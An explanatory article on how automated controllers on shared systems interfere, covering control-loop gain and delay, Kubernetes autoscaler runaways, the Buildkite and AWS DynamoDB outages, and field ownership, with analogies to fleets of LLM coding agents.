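# Conflicting automated controllers on shared systems and what they teach about AI agent fleets

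## Automatic controllers and how they come into conflict

An automatic controller is a program or device that measures something, compares the measurement with a goal and acts to reduce the difference. Controllers keep houses warm, hold power grids steady, route internet traffic, set prices in online shops and decide how many servers a website runs on. Engineers usually design each one for a single job, but many controllers work on shared state, meaning data or equipment that more than one of them can read and change. They can then undo, amplify or overwrite each other's work even when each works as designed. Control engineers have dealt with such conflicts for decades. The same problem now arises when companies run groups of AI agents, which are programs built on language models, on one codebase or set of servers.

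Controllers became common in computing fairly recently. Nolan (2019), in *Managing Systems in an Age of Dynamic Complexity*, recalled that a decade earlier most administrators added servers and configured networks by hand, so any change was either intended or the result of a failure. In large systems controllers now do that work, usually several at once with different tasks. Nolan, an engineer who runs such systems, thought it "probably impossible" to work out every way they might interact, even when they all work correctly.

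### The thermostat and its control loop

A household thermostat has all the parts of a controller. Someone sets it to 21 °C, which is the goal value, or "set point". If a sensor measures the room at 19 °C, the difference of 2 °C is the error. The thermostat turns on the heating, and a little later it measures again. This repeating cycle of measuring, comparing and acting is a control loop. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on a cluster (a group of computers that work as one), also uses control loops, and its documentation page *Controllers* introduces them with the example of a room thermostat. Its "desired state" corresponds to the temperature setting and its "current state" to the reading.

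The simplest thermostats only switch the heating on or off. Other controllers vary the size of their response, most simply by multiplying the error by a fixed number, a rule that course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call the proportional algorithm. This number, called the gain, determines how large a correction the controller makes for an error of a given size. When a room is half a degree too cold, a radiator valve with a high gain opens wide, while one with a low gain barely moves.

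Delay is the time between a correction and its effect on the measurements. The boiler has to heat the water, which heats the radiators, which heat the air, which heats the sensor. If the controller keeps calling for heat during that time, the room overshoots, because the radiators keep warming it after the sensor reaches 21 °C. A controller that can also cool will then correct in the other direction, perhaps too far again. Engineers call it oscillation when a system keeps swinging around its goal without settling. A single controller can oscillate if its gain is too high for its delay.

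### Different goals for one room

Suppose a room has a heater set to 22 °C and a separate cooler set to 20 °C. At 21 °C the room is below the heater's setting and above the cooler's, so both run. If they are equally strong, they cancel each other indefinitely and the temperature stays at 21 °C. If the heater is stronger, the room warms to 22 °C, and the heater then switches on and off to hold that temperature while the cooler runs constantly. If the cooler is stronger, the room cools to 20 °C and the heater runs constantly. At least one device is always running, because both would be off only if the room were at least 22 °C and at most 20 °C, which is impossible.

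The occupants may not notice the conflict, because the temperature stays steady and pleasant, but it raises the energy bill. Even identical settings can cause trouble. ACHR News, a trade publication for heating and cooling engineers, describes a heating valve and a cooling valve both set to 72 °F (about 22 °C). They open and close in turn, wasting energy and wearing themselves out, while the room stays at the right temperature. The usual remedy is to set the heater's target temperature below the cooler's, leaving a gap in which neither runs. Canada's energy code for buildings includes a rule that, according to National Research Council Canada, is meant to make it less likely that controls will heat and cool a space at the same time.

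Different goals do not always cause harm, and some control designs depend on them. *Split parallel control* (Forsman, Adlouni and Skogestad, 2025) describes one that is common in chemical plants. In its household example, a room is heated by hot water with a goal of 23 °C and by expensive electric heating with a goal of 22 °C. On a mild day, the hot water keeps the room at 23 °C and the electric heater stays off. On a very cold day, the temperature falls even with the hot water at its maximum, and the electric heater takes over regulation at about 22 °C.

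Forsman and colleagues simulated two controllers with goals of 50 and 52, both active at the start. The measured value stayed at 51 for about 80 minutes while the controller with the lower goal steadily reduced its output and the other raised its own, which plant operators call "fighting". Then the first output reached zero, and the second controller brought the value to 52. The conflict could end this way because both outputs push the value in the same direction. A heater and a cooler push in opposite directions, so if the heater's goal is above the cooler's, the conflict ends with one of them at full power.

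### The same goal and too much correction

Giving two controllers the same goal does not guarantee that they will work together. Take a heat pump that can both heat and cool, and suppose that at each step it removes a share k of the error, where k is its gain. Leaving aside heat lost through the walls, an error e becomes e(1 − k) at the next step. Now put a second heat pump in the room. Both read the temperature at the same moment, and each makes its full correction without allowing for the other:

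e(next) = e − k1·e − k2·e = e(1 − k1 − k2)

The table follows the error from a start at 2 °C too cold. A negative number means that the room is too warm.

| Step | One heat pump, k = 1 | Two, k = 1 each | One heat pump, k = 1.2 | Two, k = 1.2 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | −0.4 | −2.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.08 | 3.92 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −0.02 | −5.49 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.00 | 7.68 |

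With k = 1, either heat pump alone brings the room to its target temperature in a single step. Together they add twice the heat needed, then remove twice the excess, so the temperature swings forever between 2 °C too cold and 2 °C too warm. With k = 1.2, one heat pump overshoots slightly and settles within a few steps, but two multiply the error by −1.4 at each step, so the swings grow until the heat pumps reach their maximum power.

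The error shrinks to zero only if the factor 1 − k1 − k2 lies between −1 and 1. For positive gains, this means k1 + k2 must be less than 2. The same limit applies to the sum of the gains for any number of controllers, so ten identical heat pumps each need a gain below 0.2. Someone who tested a single heat pump would find every gain below 2 acceptable and would see no sign of the tighter limit.

Forsman and colleagues derive the corresponding condition for industrial controllers. They use the gain margin, the factor by which engineers could raise a controller's gain before its loop became unstable. Two controllers that share a goal and have loops that respond the same way are stable together if 1/GM1 + 1/GM2 is less than 1, where GM1 and GM2 are their gain margins. A heat pump in the example has a gain margin of 2/k, so the condition again becomes k1 + k2 < 2. They advise giving each controller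 a margin of at least 2. In simulations with a margin of only 1.31, two controllers with goals of 50 and 52 eventually settled because one of them reached its limit and dropped out. With closer goals of 50 and 51, they oscillated without end.

The swings grow because both heat pumps correct the same reading. If they take turns instead, and the second one measures only after the first one's correction has taken effect, the error after a full round is e(1 − k1)(1 − k2). With k = 1.2 for each, an error of 2 °C shrinks to 0.08 °C.

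When controllers act continuously and without delay, adding their gains together can even help. Åström and Hägglund (2006), in *Interaction*, a chapter of a textbook on industrial control, analyse two motors that turn one shaft, each correcting in proportion to the error in speed. The gains add up, and the shaft reaches a steady speed sooner. Problems arise when each controller also accumulates past errors (integral action) to remove the small error that proportional correction leaves behind. In their simulation, the second motor's controller briefly received a false reading. The shaft later returned to the right speed, but the first motor now carried much more of the load and the second was braking against it. Neither controller had any error left to correct, so the imbalance stayed. Their remedy is to let a single controller accumulate the error and divide its output between the motors.

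Controllers that regulate different quantities can still disturb each other if adjusting one quantity also shifts the other. *PID Controllers, 2nd Edition*, an earlier textbook by the same two engineers, works through a case in which each of two controllers performs well at a gain of 19 when the other is switched off. When both are on, the system is unstable. The gains had to come down to 2 and 0.8 to get acceptable behaviour, and the responses became much slower.

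### Conflict and faulty parts

Engineers can find a faulty part by testing it alone and fix the problem by replacing it, but neither step works when two controllers conflict. Each controller passes the test, and a new copy would behave the same way. The *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas's guide to analysing hazards in complex systems, collects accidents in which every component met its requirements. In one, a car rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the state's ferries carried the cars with their engines off, the devices disabled them, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks had pulled the cars off.

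Traditional safety analysis estimates how likely each part is to fail and combines the estimates. Leveson and Thomas point out that this works only if parts behave the same alone as in the whole and no feedback runs between them. Controllers on a shared system violate both conditions. Redundancy, which ordinarily protects against unreliable parts, can then cause harm. Adding a second heat pump as a backup, running alongside the first, was enough to produce the growing swings in the table.

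Real incidents often combine the two. Nolan describes a Google Cloud outage of more than three hours in June 2019, in which the controller for data-centre maintenance shut down many copies of the program that controlled the network. The outage required two wrong settings and a software bug as well as the overlap between the controllers. Constant activity also does not prove that controllers are in conflict. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a cluster may never reach a stable state, and this is harmless as long as the controllers can still make useful changes.

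### Five kinds of conflict

Five kinds of conflict recur in documented cases from computing, markets and power grids. In one, a controller acts on delayed information. Its reading does not yet include a correction already under way, whether its own or another controller's, so it corrects the same error again. The paired heat pumps do this. So do autoscalers, programs that add or remove servers as demand changes, if they order more servers while the last batch is still starting.

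Controllers may also overwrite the same record, such as the directory entry that directs visitors to a website. Either the last version written remains, even if it is based on older information, or each controller keeps restoring its own version after the other changes it. Kubernetes uses labels to prevent a related mistake. Several of its controllers create Pods, the units in which it runs programs, and each controller uses the labels to identify its own Pods so that it does not delete the others.

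In markets, controllers often react to one another's outputs. When two sellers' programs each calculate a price from the other's, every change by one feeds into the other's next calculation, and prices can climb or collapse even when costs and demand stay the same.

Other controllers conflict because their designers or owners gave them goals or rankings that no single state of the system can satisfy together. The heater set to 22 °C and the cooler set to 20 °C are the simplest case, and internet routers with clashing rankings of routes are a more complicated one. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) simulated a local power network in which one program minimised cost and another kept reserves for emergencies. In the evening, when electricity was expensive, the cost program called for discharging the batteries at about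 0.34 megawatts, while the reserve program called for charging them at the same rate.

In the remaining kind of conflict, a controller protects its own equipment by shifting the burden to others. A protective relay disconnects a power line before the line overheats. The current then shifts to neighbouring lines, whose relays may disconnect them in turn. This can lead to a cascade, a chain of failures in which each one overloads or disturbs the parts still running.

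These five kinds describe how the controllers affect each other, and one incident can involve several. Poudel and colleagues instead sort conflicts by their causes, which include misaligned goals, partial information, poor timing and fragmented authority. Fragmented authority can lead to any of the five kinds.

### AI agents as controllers

An LLM agent is a large language model (a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce text) that pursues a task by calling tools that read and change an environment. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes its working cycle: the agent reasons, calls a tool, observes the result and updates its state, and repeats until the task is complete or it reaches a limit on time, cost or number of turns. This closely resembles a control loop, in which the task supplies the goal, a file or a test result serves as the measurement, and an edit or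 a command is the correction. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) points out that the feedback is text, such as an error message, whereas a thermostat's is a number. An agent therefore has no gain that an engineer could simply read off and add up. It does have a delay, and *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the thinking phase at seconds to minutes and the tool call that follows at milliseconds.

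An agent fleet is a group of LLM agents working at the same time in one environment, whether or not they share an owner. *CoAgent* (2026) lists products that already run fleets. The programming tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor work on tasks in parallel, and Kimi Agent Swarm coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job. Yang and colleagues illustrate the risk with two coding agents. One reads a file and starts writing code that calls a function in it. While it is still working, the other renames that function while tidying the code. Both agents complete their tasks correctly, but the program no longer works. Control theory has so far offered little help with such cases. *The CASE Framework*, a 2026 proposal for governing companies' AI agents, surveys three lines of work that apply the theory to LLM agents, and finds that all three analyse a single agent's loop and none explains what happens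 when agents interact.

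## Autoscalers and the effect of delay

An autoscaler can measure the load on a website every few seconds, but a new machine may take most of a minute to start, so the autoscaler can request the same capacity again before the machine is ready. Many systems run two autoscalers together, and the slower one then creates the delay that leads the faster one to make this error.

### Two autoscalers in one cluster

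Kubernetes runs each copy of a program in a Pod and each Pod on a node, which is usually a virtual machine rented from a cloud provider. Before a Pod can start, Kubernetes has to find a node with enough free processor time and memory, which engineers call headroom. If no node has enough headroom, the Pod waits.

The horizontal autoscaler sets the number of Pods, and a second program, the node autoscaler, sets the number of machines. Kubernetes' *Node Autoscaling* explains that the node autoscaler adds machines when Pods do not fit on the existing ones and removes underused ones. When load rises, the horizontal autoscaler creates Pods, and the node autoscaler then adds any machines they need. The company pays for extra machines only while it needs them.

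Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives the rule for the number of Pods, in which "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number:

desired = ceil(current × measured / target)

If ten Pods use 90% of their processor allowance and the target is 60%, the rule gives 15 Pods. By default, the autoscaler repeats the calculation every 15 seconds and does nothing if the measured value is within 10% of the target. When removing Pods, it applies the highest count it calculated during a stabilisation window of 300 seconds. The default window for adding Pods is zero, and every 15 seconds the autoscaler may double the count or add four Pods, whichever is more.

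The rule makes the whole correction at once, like a heat pump with a gain of 1. This works well if the next measurement already includes the correction's effect. Karpenter, a widely used node autoscaler, launches machines in under a minute, according to AWS's *Scale cluster compute with Karpenter and Cluster Autoscaler*. Even if a launch takes only 40 seconds, there is time for three measurements before the first new machine is running.

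### A runaway in numbers

Suppose ten copies of a program carry twice their target load, so the program needs 20 copies. The cluster has no spare capacity, and new machines take 40 seconds to start. The table shows the results of the rule in its simplest form, where "current" means the number of copies already requested.

| Time | Copies running | Measured / target | Copies requested |
|---|---|---|---|
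| Before the first reading | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 0 seconds | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 15 seconds | 10 | 2 | 40 |
| 30 seconds | 10 | 2 | 80 |

The first request was correct, but the next two repeated the correction because the measurement did not yet reflect the effect of the first. If the node autoscaler provides machines for all 80 copies, the load per copy drops to a quarter of the target and the rule gives 20 again. The stabilisation window, meant to prevent needless removals, then keeps the surplus copies running for another five minutes.

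### Which metrics let the count compound

The real autoscaler has a safeguard against this error. When it scales on processor use and would add Pods, it counts every Pod that is not yet ready as using 0% and recalculates the average. In the example, ten copies at twice the target and ten at zero average out at the target, so the count stays at 20. The autoscaler still responds to real growth. If the load on the ten running copies rises to three times the target, the average over all 20 copies is 1.5 times the target, so the autoscaler raises the count to 30, which is what the load needs. An older version of the autoscaler's source code, Kubernetes (2016), applies the same rule to Pods that are waiting for a machine, for any metric that each Pod reports separately.

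Other metrics describe something outside the Pods, such as the length of a job queue, and engineers can give them two types of target. A "Value" target applies to the whole reading. The autoscaler divides the reading by the target and multiplies this ratio by the number of Pods that are running and ready. Ten ready Pods and a ratio of 2 give 20, even if other Pods are waiting. An "AverageValue" target applies to the reading per Pod. With a target of ten jobs per Pod, the autoscaler divides a queue of 200 jobs by ten and gets 20, regardless of how many Pods already exist.

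| Type of metric | New copies still waiting for machines | New copies ready, reading unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of what each Pod reports | stays at 20 | 40, then 80 |
| One outside reading, "Value" target | stays at 20 | 40, then 80 |
| One outside reading, "AverageValue" target | stays at 20 | stays at 20 |

Under the standard rules, the number of Pods grows from 10 to 20, 40 and 80 only if new Pods become ready and the metric still does not fall. Waiting alone does not cause this growth. According to a comment in the Kubernetes source code, in a copy that NetApp hosts, users must use a metric that decreases as the number of Pods increases.

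Queue length with a "Value" target easily breaks this requirement. In *Horizontal pod Autoscaler scales custom metric too aggressively on GKE*, a user had set a target of one message and a maximum of ten Pods, and two messages drove the count to ten. As long as both messages stay in the queue, the rule keeps doubling the count, from one Pod to 2, 4, 8 and then 16, which the maximum cuts to 10. The reply recommended an average target, which would have given two Pods.

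Programs that work hard while starting up can cause the same problem. If a program reports that it is ready before it finishes this work, the autoscaler treats the work as demand and may add more copies, which then start up the same way. Kubernetes therefore advises users to delay the ready signal until the start-up work is over. Deployments can also inflate the number of Pods, because an autoscaler using external metrics counts old Pods that are shutting down but still ready. If five old Pods overlap with ten new ones and the metric is twice its target, the autoscaler requests 30 Pods instead of 20.

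### The Buildkite outage of 25 August 2026

Buildkite, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams, described an outage in which background workers kept requesting Pods while machines were starting (Buildkite, 2026). The company had been moving its programs to a Kubernetes cluster at Amazon for four months, and the cluster had grown steadily. The programs used CoreDNS, an internal directory service, to look up the network addresses of databases and queues. CoreDNS ran on three Pods, and no autoscaler adjusted that number.

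Buildkite had also recently moved urgent notification jobs out of a general pool of workers and into their own pool. To keep either pool from running short, engineers gave each the original pool's high maximum, so together the two could grow to twice the old limit. They intended to lower both maximums later.

At 22:44 UTC a deployment started many new Pods and used up the headroom, so the cluster began to add machines. Some background workers, including those for notifications, were scaling up at the same time, so their new Pods were delayed. The metrics that had triggered the scaling did not change, and the services requested even more Pods. Their maximums were set too high to limit the growth.

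The new Pods and machines, on top of the deployment, changed the cluster unusually fast and overloaded CoreDNS. Query processing time rose from under 1 millisecond to about 780 milliseconds. Unanswered queries accumulated until all three CoreDNS Pods exceeded their memory limits and Kubernetes restarted them. Programs that had received no answer retried their queries, which helped keep the restarted service from recovering.

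From 22:47, customers could not create builds through the website or the API. Engineers paused deployments, raised the number of CoreDNS Pods from three to twelve, and gave each one four times the memory. The new Pods were working by 23:12, and Buildkite had cleared the backlog by 23:16.

A defective monitoring query contributed to the incident by hiding that CoreDNS was slowing down as the cluster grew. Buildkite had also put off its plan to let CoreDNS scale automatically. *Thoughts on the Buildkite Aug 25 incident*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, attributes the surge to two control loops interacting with a delay between them, and points out that CoreDNS had no control loop of its own. The blogger had never seen engineers test a system by suddenly multiplying one service's Pods. Most load tests send extra traffic to an otherwise steady system, which would not reproduce this surge.

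Buildkite did not publish the scaling metric or the peak number of Pods. Under the standard Kubernetes rules, the autoscaler would have added Pods once, then stopped while they were waiting and the metric was unchanged. Perhaps machines arrived in batches, so some new workers became ready while the metric stayed high, or perhaps Buildkite's autoscaling followed a different rule. Buildkite later announced changes involving CoreDNS and other critical services, but none to the workers' maximums.

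### When more copies make the reading worse

Fifteen days later, on 9 September, autoscaling contributed to another outage at the same company. This time the new Pods started quickly and made the problem worse. Several of the company's services shared a cluster of Redis, a fast data store, in which each node accepted at most 65,000 connections (Buildkite, 2026). Normal use already took up 60–80% of the capacity.

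At 18:43:10, connections to one Redis node began to time out. Programs tried to reconnect, the node rejected new connections, and customers' requests slowed down. The autoscaler responded by adding Pods, doubling their number within a minute. Each new Pod opened its own connections to Redis. By 18:44, several nodes had reached their limit, which slowed requests further and triggered more scaling. The number of Pods stopped growing at 18:50, when it reached its maximum of about five times the starting number. Errors stopped by 19:10, but a routine deployment at 20:02 set off the same loop, and the second disruption lasted until 20:28.

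A correction normally reduces the error, though it sometimes overshoots. In this loop, corrections increased the error, so smaller or slower ones would only have delayed the growth. Only a limit on the number of Pods, more capacity in Redis, or a metric unaffected by Redis could have broken the loop.

An overshoot can end without intervention if the reading the autoscaler acts on recovers. GitLab's *2022-04-06* (2022) describes a fault at Google's cloud service that made most requests to GitLab's software platform fail for about two minutes. The number of Pods peaked at roughly 50% above its earlier level a minute and a half after service had recovered, then returned to that level less than nine minutes later. GitLab listed no customer impact beyond the original two minutes.

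### Horizontal and vertical autoscalers

Kubernetes users can also install a vertical autoscaler, which resizes each Pod by changing its "request", the amount of processor time and memory that Kubernetes reserves for it. The vertical autoscaler sets the request to the Pods' observed usage plus a default safety margin of 15%, according to *shoot pod autoscaling best practices*, a guide from Gardener, a project for managing Kubernetes clusters. The horizontal autoscaler usually acts on utilisation, which is usage divided by the request, so each time the vertical autoscaler changes the request, it also changes the utilisation that the horizontal autoscaler measures.

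Take a program that needs ten processor cores in total. It runs in ten Pods, each of which uses one core and requests two, so utilisation is 50%, and that is also the horizontal autoscaler's target. The vertical autoscaler now reduces the request to 1.15 cores. Utilisation jumps to 87% although the load has not changed, and the horizontal autoscaler raises the count:

ceil(10 × 87 / 50) = 18

Each of the 18 Pods now uses about 0.56 cores, so the vertical autoscaler lowers the request to 0.64. Utilisation returns to 87%, and the Pod count rises to 32, then 56, and on to the maximum. With a horizontal target of 100%, the count would drift down from ten to seven, where rounding stops it. The real count would change more slowly than in this calculation, because the vertical autoscaler also considers past usage and waits before replacing Pods whose requests are roughly right. But the two goals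 are as incompatible as those of the heater and the cooler, since the horizontal autoscaler pushes utilisation towards 50% and the vertical autoscaler pushes it towards 87%.

*Known limitations*, a page of the vertical autoscaler's documentation, advises against using it with the horizontal autoscaler on the same resource metric. Users can, for example, let the vertical autoscaler handle memory and the horizontal one processor time. Gardener's guide considers the combination safe even on the same metric if the horizontal autoscaler scales on absolute usage. In its example, a target of one core per Pod results in ten Pods whatever the request is. The vertical autoscaler settles on a request of 1.15 cores, and neither autoscaler needs to make further changes.

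A single horizontal autoscaler can scale on several metrics, so each metric does not need its own controller. The autoscaler calculates a Pod count for each metric and applies the largest. If one metric is missing and the others give counts below the current number of Pods, it does not remove any Pods.

### Windows, rate limits and caps

A stabilisation window for increases makes the autoscaler wait until the need for more Pods has lasted a set time, which is 30 seconds in Gardener's example. If the metric stays high, the Pod count can then double about once per window instead of once every 15 seconds. The window prevents repeated corrections altogether only if it is longer than the delay between requesting Pods and the metric changing as a result.

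That protection lets a backlog build when the load has really risen. Suppose each copy of a program handles one job a second and arrivals jump from 10 to 20 a second. Ten copies fall behind by ten jobs a second. If new copies take 60 seconds to start, 600 jobs are waiting when they begin work, and adding a 75-second window raises the backlog to 1,350. Twenty copies can keep up with new arrivals but cannot reduce the backlog. With 25 copies, clearing 600 jobs takes two minutes and clearing 1,350 takes four and a half. Some overshoot is therefore useful after a delay, which makes it harder to tell runaway scaling from a sensible response.

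Delaying a decrease mostly costs money. Gardener's example removes a Pod only after fewer Pods have been needed for 30 minutes, and then removes at most one every five minutes. Going from ten Pods to one therefore takes at least 70 minutes, during which the company pays for idle capacity.

Rate limits restrict how many Pods the autoscaler can add or remove in a given period. By default, Kubernetes allows the count to double every 15 seconds, so the default limit would not slow the sequence 10, 20, 40, 80. A limit of four Pods a minute would hold the count at 14 during the 40 seconds that the machines need to start. But if demand really required 80 Pods, the autoscaler would take 17 minutes to reach that count under the same limit.

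After the September outage, Buildkite lengthened its autoscaler's window for scaling up and raised the utilisation level at which scaling begins, so that brief slowdowns would no longer trigger it. But a higher threshold also leaves Pods with less spare capacity when a real increase in load starts. The company also limited how many extra Pods a deployment could create and increased Redis's connection capacity by a third.

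A cap limits how many Pods a service can have. It works even when the metric is misleading, and in September the cap ended the growth, although too late to prevent the outage. If a cap is too low, a service cannot get the capacity it needs, and the Surfing Complexity post reports frequent overloads for this reason. *Buildkite's Increased latency and error rates (2026)* shows the effect of such a shortage. In May engineers moved some services back to an older platform and forgot to turn autoscaling back on. The services could not keep up with incoming work, and the affected customers had limited notification outages of 35 to 58 minutes.

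Separate caps also do not limit the total load on a resource that several services share. Buildkite's two worker pools each stayed under a maximum that had once applied to both together. It is safer to set a combined cap based on the shared resource's capacity. If a Redis node accepts 65,000 connections and each Pod opens 50, all services together can have at most 1,300 Pods. If deployments temporarily add a quarter more Pods, the combined cap has to be 1,040. After September, Buildkite began to review its limits so that growth in its programs could not require more connections than were available.

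Companies can also shorten the delay itself. Giant Swarm's *Autoscaling Kubernetes clusters* describes keeping a spare machine running, filled with placeholder Pods that do no work. When real Pods need the space, Kubernetes evicts the placeholders, and the real Pods can start at once. The placeholders then need a machine, so the node autoscaler starts a new one in the background. A company using this method pays for the spare machine all the time, and during a large surge, Pods that don't fit on it still have to wait.

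## Controllers that overwrite the same record

The autoscaler is often not the only controller that writes to the record of how many Pods a program should run. Many companies keep a cluster's intended configuration in files and run a deployment tool that corrects the cluster when it differs from them. If the files also specify the number of Pods, the deployment tool and the autoscaler both set that number.

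### Two values for one setting

*When Kubernetes controllers fight over replicas* (2026) describes such a conflict in a live service. An autoscaler called KEDA was configured to save money by reducing the service to zero Pods when nobody was using it. The deployment tool, ArgoCD, applied configuration files that specified one Pod. After an idle period, KEDA changed the number to zero, ArgoCD changed it back to match the files, and a new Pod started. The cycle repeated every six minutes.

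In the program's logs this looked like a series of crashes, but Kubernetes' restart counter was at zero. When a program crashes, Kubernetes normally restarts it inside the same Pod and the counter rises. Here every start was in a Pod with a new name, so something was deleting Pods and creating others.

The engineers had already written a rule telling ArgoCD to ignore the number of Pods. But the rule was part of ArgoCD's own settings, which someone had installed by hand and no tool kept up to date. So the change that let KEDA scale to zero reached the cluster without the rule that would have made it safe. The engineers then applied the rule and had ArgoCD manage its own settings from the files as well.

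They also raised KEDA's minimum to one Pod, so that users would not have to wait for a Pod to start. That alone would have stopped the six-minute cycle, because both tools would have set an idle service to one Pod. But without the rule, the conflict would have returned as soon as KEDA needed a second Pod.

### Field ownership

Google Cloud calls this a controller fight. Its deployment tool, Config Sync, reports an error if an object it manages changes more than five times a minute. An engineer can then compare successive versions of the record to see which value keeps changing. KEDA and ArgoCD made two changes every six minutes, far too few to trigger this error.

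Most of Google's remedies leave only one controller managing the setting. Engineers can delete the setting from the files so that only the other controller sets it, turn off the other controller, or stop managing the object with Config Sync. They can also copy the other controller's value into the files, but this works only for a fixed value, not for one that an autoscaler keeps changing.

Kubernetes can track which controller owns each field, or setting, in a record, as its *Server-Side Apply* explains. Each controller submits only the fields it manages, and Kubernetes records that controller as their owner. If another controller then submits a different value for one of those fields, Kubernetes rejects the change and reports a conflict. The second controller can force its value and become the owner, drop the field from its own configuration, or accept the existing value and become a joint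 owner.

Field ownership, which lets each program change its own fields and leave the rest alone, also helps controllers that do not disagree about any value. Strimzi, a project for running the messaging system Kafka on Kubernetes, used to restore whole records to its own version. If another program had added something to a record, Strimzi erased the addition and the other program put it back. The project reported that this could lead to an endless loop of updates, and added support for field ownership to prevent it.

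A field can be reset if its old owner gives it up before the new owner takes over. Suppose a user's configuration specifies three Pods and the user turns on the horizontal autoscaler. If the user deletes the number from the configuration before the autoscaler has written its own, the field has no owner and Kubernetes resets it to the default of one, even if the service is busy. The simplest safe method is to leave the number in place until Kubernetes reports a conflict, which shows that the autoscaler has taken over the field.

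Field ownership keeps controllers from overwriting each other only if people have decided which controller should own which field. Kubernetes enforces ownership only for controllers that use this method, and an ordinary update still succeeds and takes over the field. Kubernetes also recommends that controllers always force their changes to objects they own, because they may not be able to resolve conflicts themselves. If two controllers follow this advice for the same field, they will still overwrite each other.

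### The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025

Ownership is less useful when several controllers are supposed to write the same record. Engineers often run several copies of a controller so that the others can continue if one fails. The copies have the same goal, but one may be using older information. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how this disabled DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, in the Northern Virginia region. All times here are Pacific Daylight Time.

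Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. For DynamoDB, these machines are load balancers, which distribute incoming requests. AWS uses two kinds of controller to keep their addresses current. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers' health and capacity and regularly produces a new plan, which lists the load balancers to use and how much traffic each should get. DNS Enactors then write the plan into DNS. Three Enactors work independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one group fails.

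Each plan covered several endpoints, the names that customers' programs connect to. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It then updated the endpoints one at a time, waiting and retrying if another Enactor was updating the same endpoint.

On the night of 19 October, one Enactor had to retry several endpoints and fell far behind. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of the newest to all endpoints. It then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one just applied. At the same moment, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main endpoint and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had succeeded long before, but the result was now out of date. The clean-up deleted the old plan while it was in use, which emptied the main endpoint's DNS record at 11:48 pm.

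The table replays the sequence with invented plan numbers.

| Step | Delayed Enactor | Second Enactor | Plan in use at the main endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is newer than 109, then starts | Has not started | 109 |
| 2 | Keeps retrying other endpoints | Applies plan 145 everywhere | 145 |
| 3 | Writes plan 110 | Starts deleting plans much older than 145 | 110 |
| 4 | Has finished with this endpoint | Deletes plan 110 | None |

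This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which actions happen. If the delayed Enactor had written plan 110 slightly earlier, the second Enactor would have replaced it with plan 145 and nobody would have noticed.

Later plans could not repair the record, though they would have corrected an ordinary mistake. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained why in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Whenever an Enactor installed a plan, it also saved the previous one as a fallback, and the directory accepted either both changes or neither. With the active plan gone, there was nothing to save. The software could not handle this, so every later update failed, whichever Enactor attempted it.

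Many of the engineers' repair tools also relied on a working Enactor. The engineers traced the outage to DNS by 12:38 am and restored the records manually by 2:25 am. Customers' programs could connect again over the next 15 minutes as stored copies of the empty answer expired. Running three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of a machine but also made the race possible. Since all three used the same software, none could repair the result.

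### Health checks that switched back and forth

During the database outage, the programs that manage the physical servers running AWS's virtual machines lost contact with many of those servers. Once the database was restored, reconnecting took so long that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. At 4:14 am engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the programs, and by 5:28 am the programs had reconnected to all the servers. The system that gives each new virtual machine its network settings then had a large backlog, so new machines started without a working connection.

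A separate controller checks the health of AWS's network load balancers and the machines behind them. It removes any that fail from DNS and restores them when they pass. That morning it was putting new machines into service before their network settings had fully arrived. AWS reports that checks then alternated between failing and passing, even for healthy equipment, so the controller repeatedly removed capacity from DNS and restored it.

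The constant changes overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover, which directs traffic away from a whole group of data centres, and some load balancers lost working capacity they needed. From 7:04 am, other automation also reacted to the failed checks by shutting down machines used by Lambda, a service that runs customers' code, while replacements were still hard to start.

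Engineers stopped the connection errors at 9:36 am by switching off automatic failover, which brought all the healthy capacity back. They turned it on again at 2:09 pm, after the virtual machine service had recovered. AWS later announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover. The limit reduces the damage when the checks are wrong, though it does not make them more accurate. In a real failure, it could keep some traffic going to broken machines for longer.

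AWS had meanwhile disabled the Planner and the Enactors in every region, which left the existing DNS records in place. According to Kazuya's transcript, the team had a tested fix by 22 October and had installed it everywhere by 28 October. Howard said ordinary tests might run a million times without producing the order of events that caused the failure. The team therefore built a mathematical model of the system and had a program check the possible sequences. The original design turned out to be correct, but the software had gradually drifted from it in small details.

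### Version checks, leases and fencing tokens

The delayed Enactor checked its plan's age much too early. A version check tests, at the moment of writing, whether the record has changed since the writer read it. In the example, the Enactor would submit plan 110 on the condition that plan 109 was still in use, and the directory would refuse the change because plan 145 was there instead. The test and the write must be a single step, or another Enactor could write between them. An LLM agent can leave an even longer gap between reading and writing, because it may spend minutes reasoning before it edits a file.

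AWS already had a way to check a record and write an update in one step. Each update began by deleting a small DNS record, specifying the contents the Enactor expected, and the DNS service rejected the whole update if the record had changed. The Enactors used this check only to confirm which of them had the right to write. A similar record containing the plan number would have blocked the old plan.

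A rule that accepts only newer plans makes it harder to return to an old plan on purpose. To go back from plan 145 to plan 140, engineers would have to reissue plan 140's contents as plan 146. As another safeguard, the clean-up could confirm, in the same step as the deletion, that the plan was not in use. Plan 110 would then have stayed in place, and customers would have received an outdated list of load balancers until the next plan arrived. An outdated list would probably have done far less harm than an empty one.

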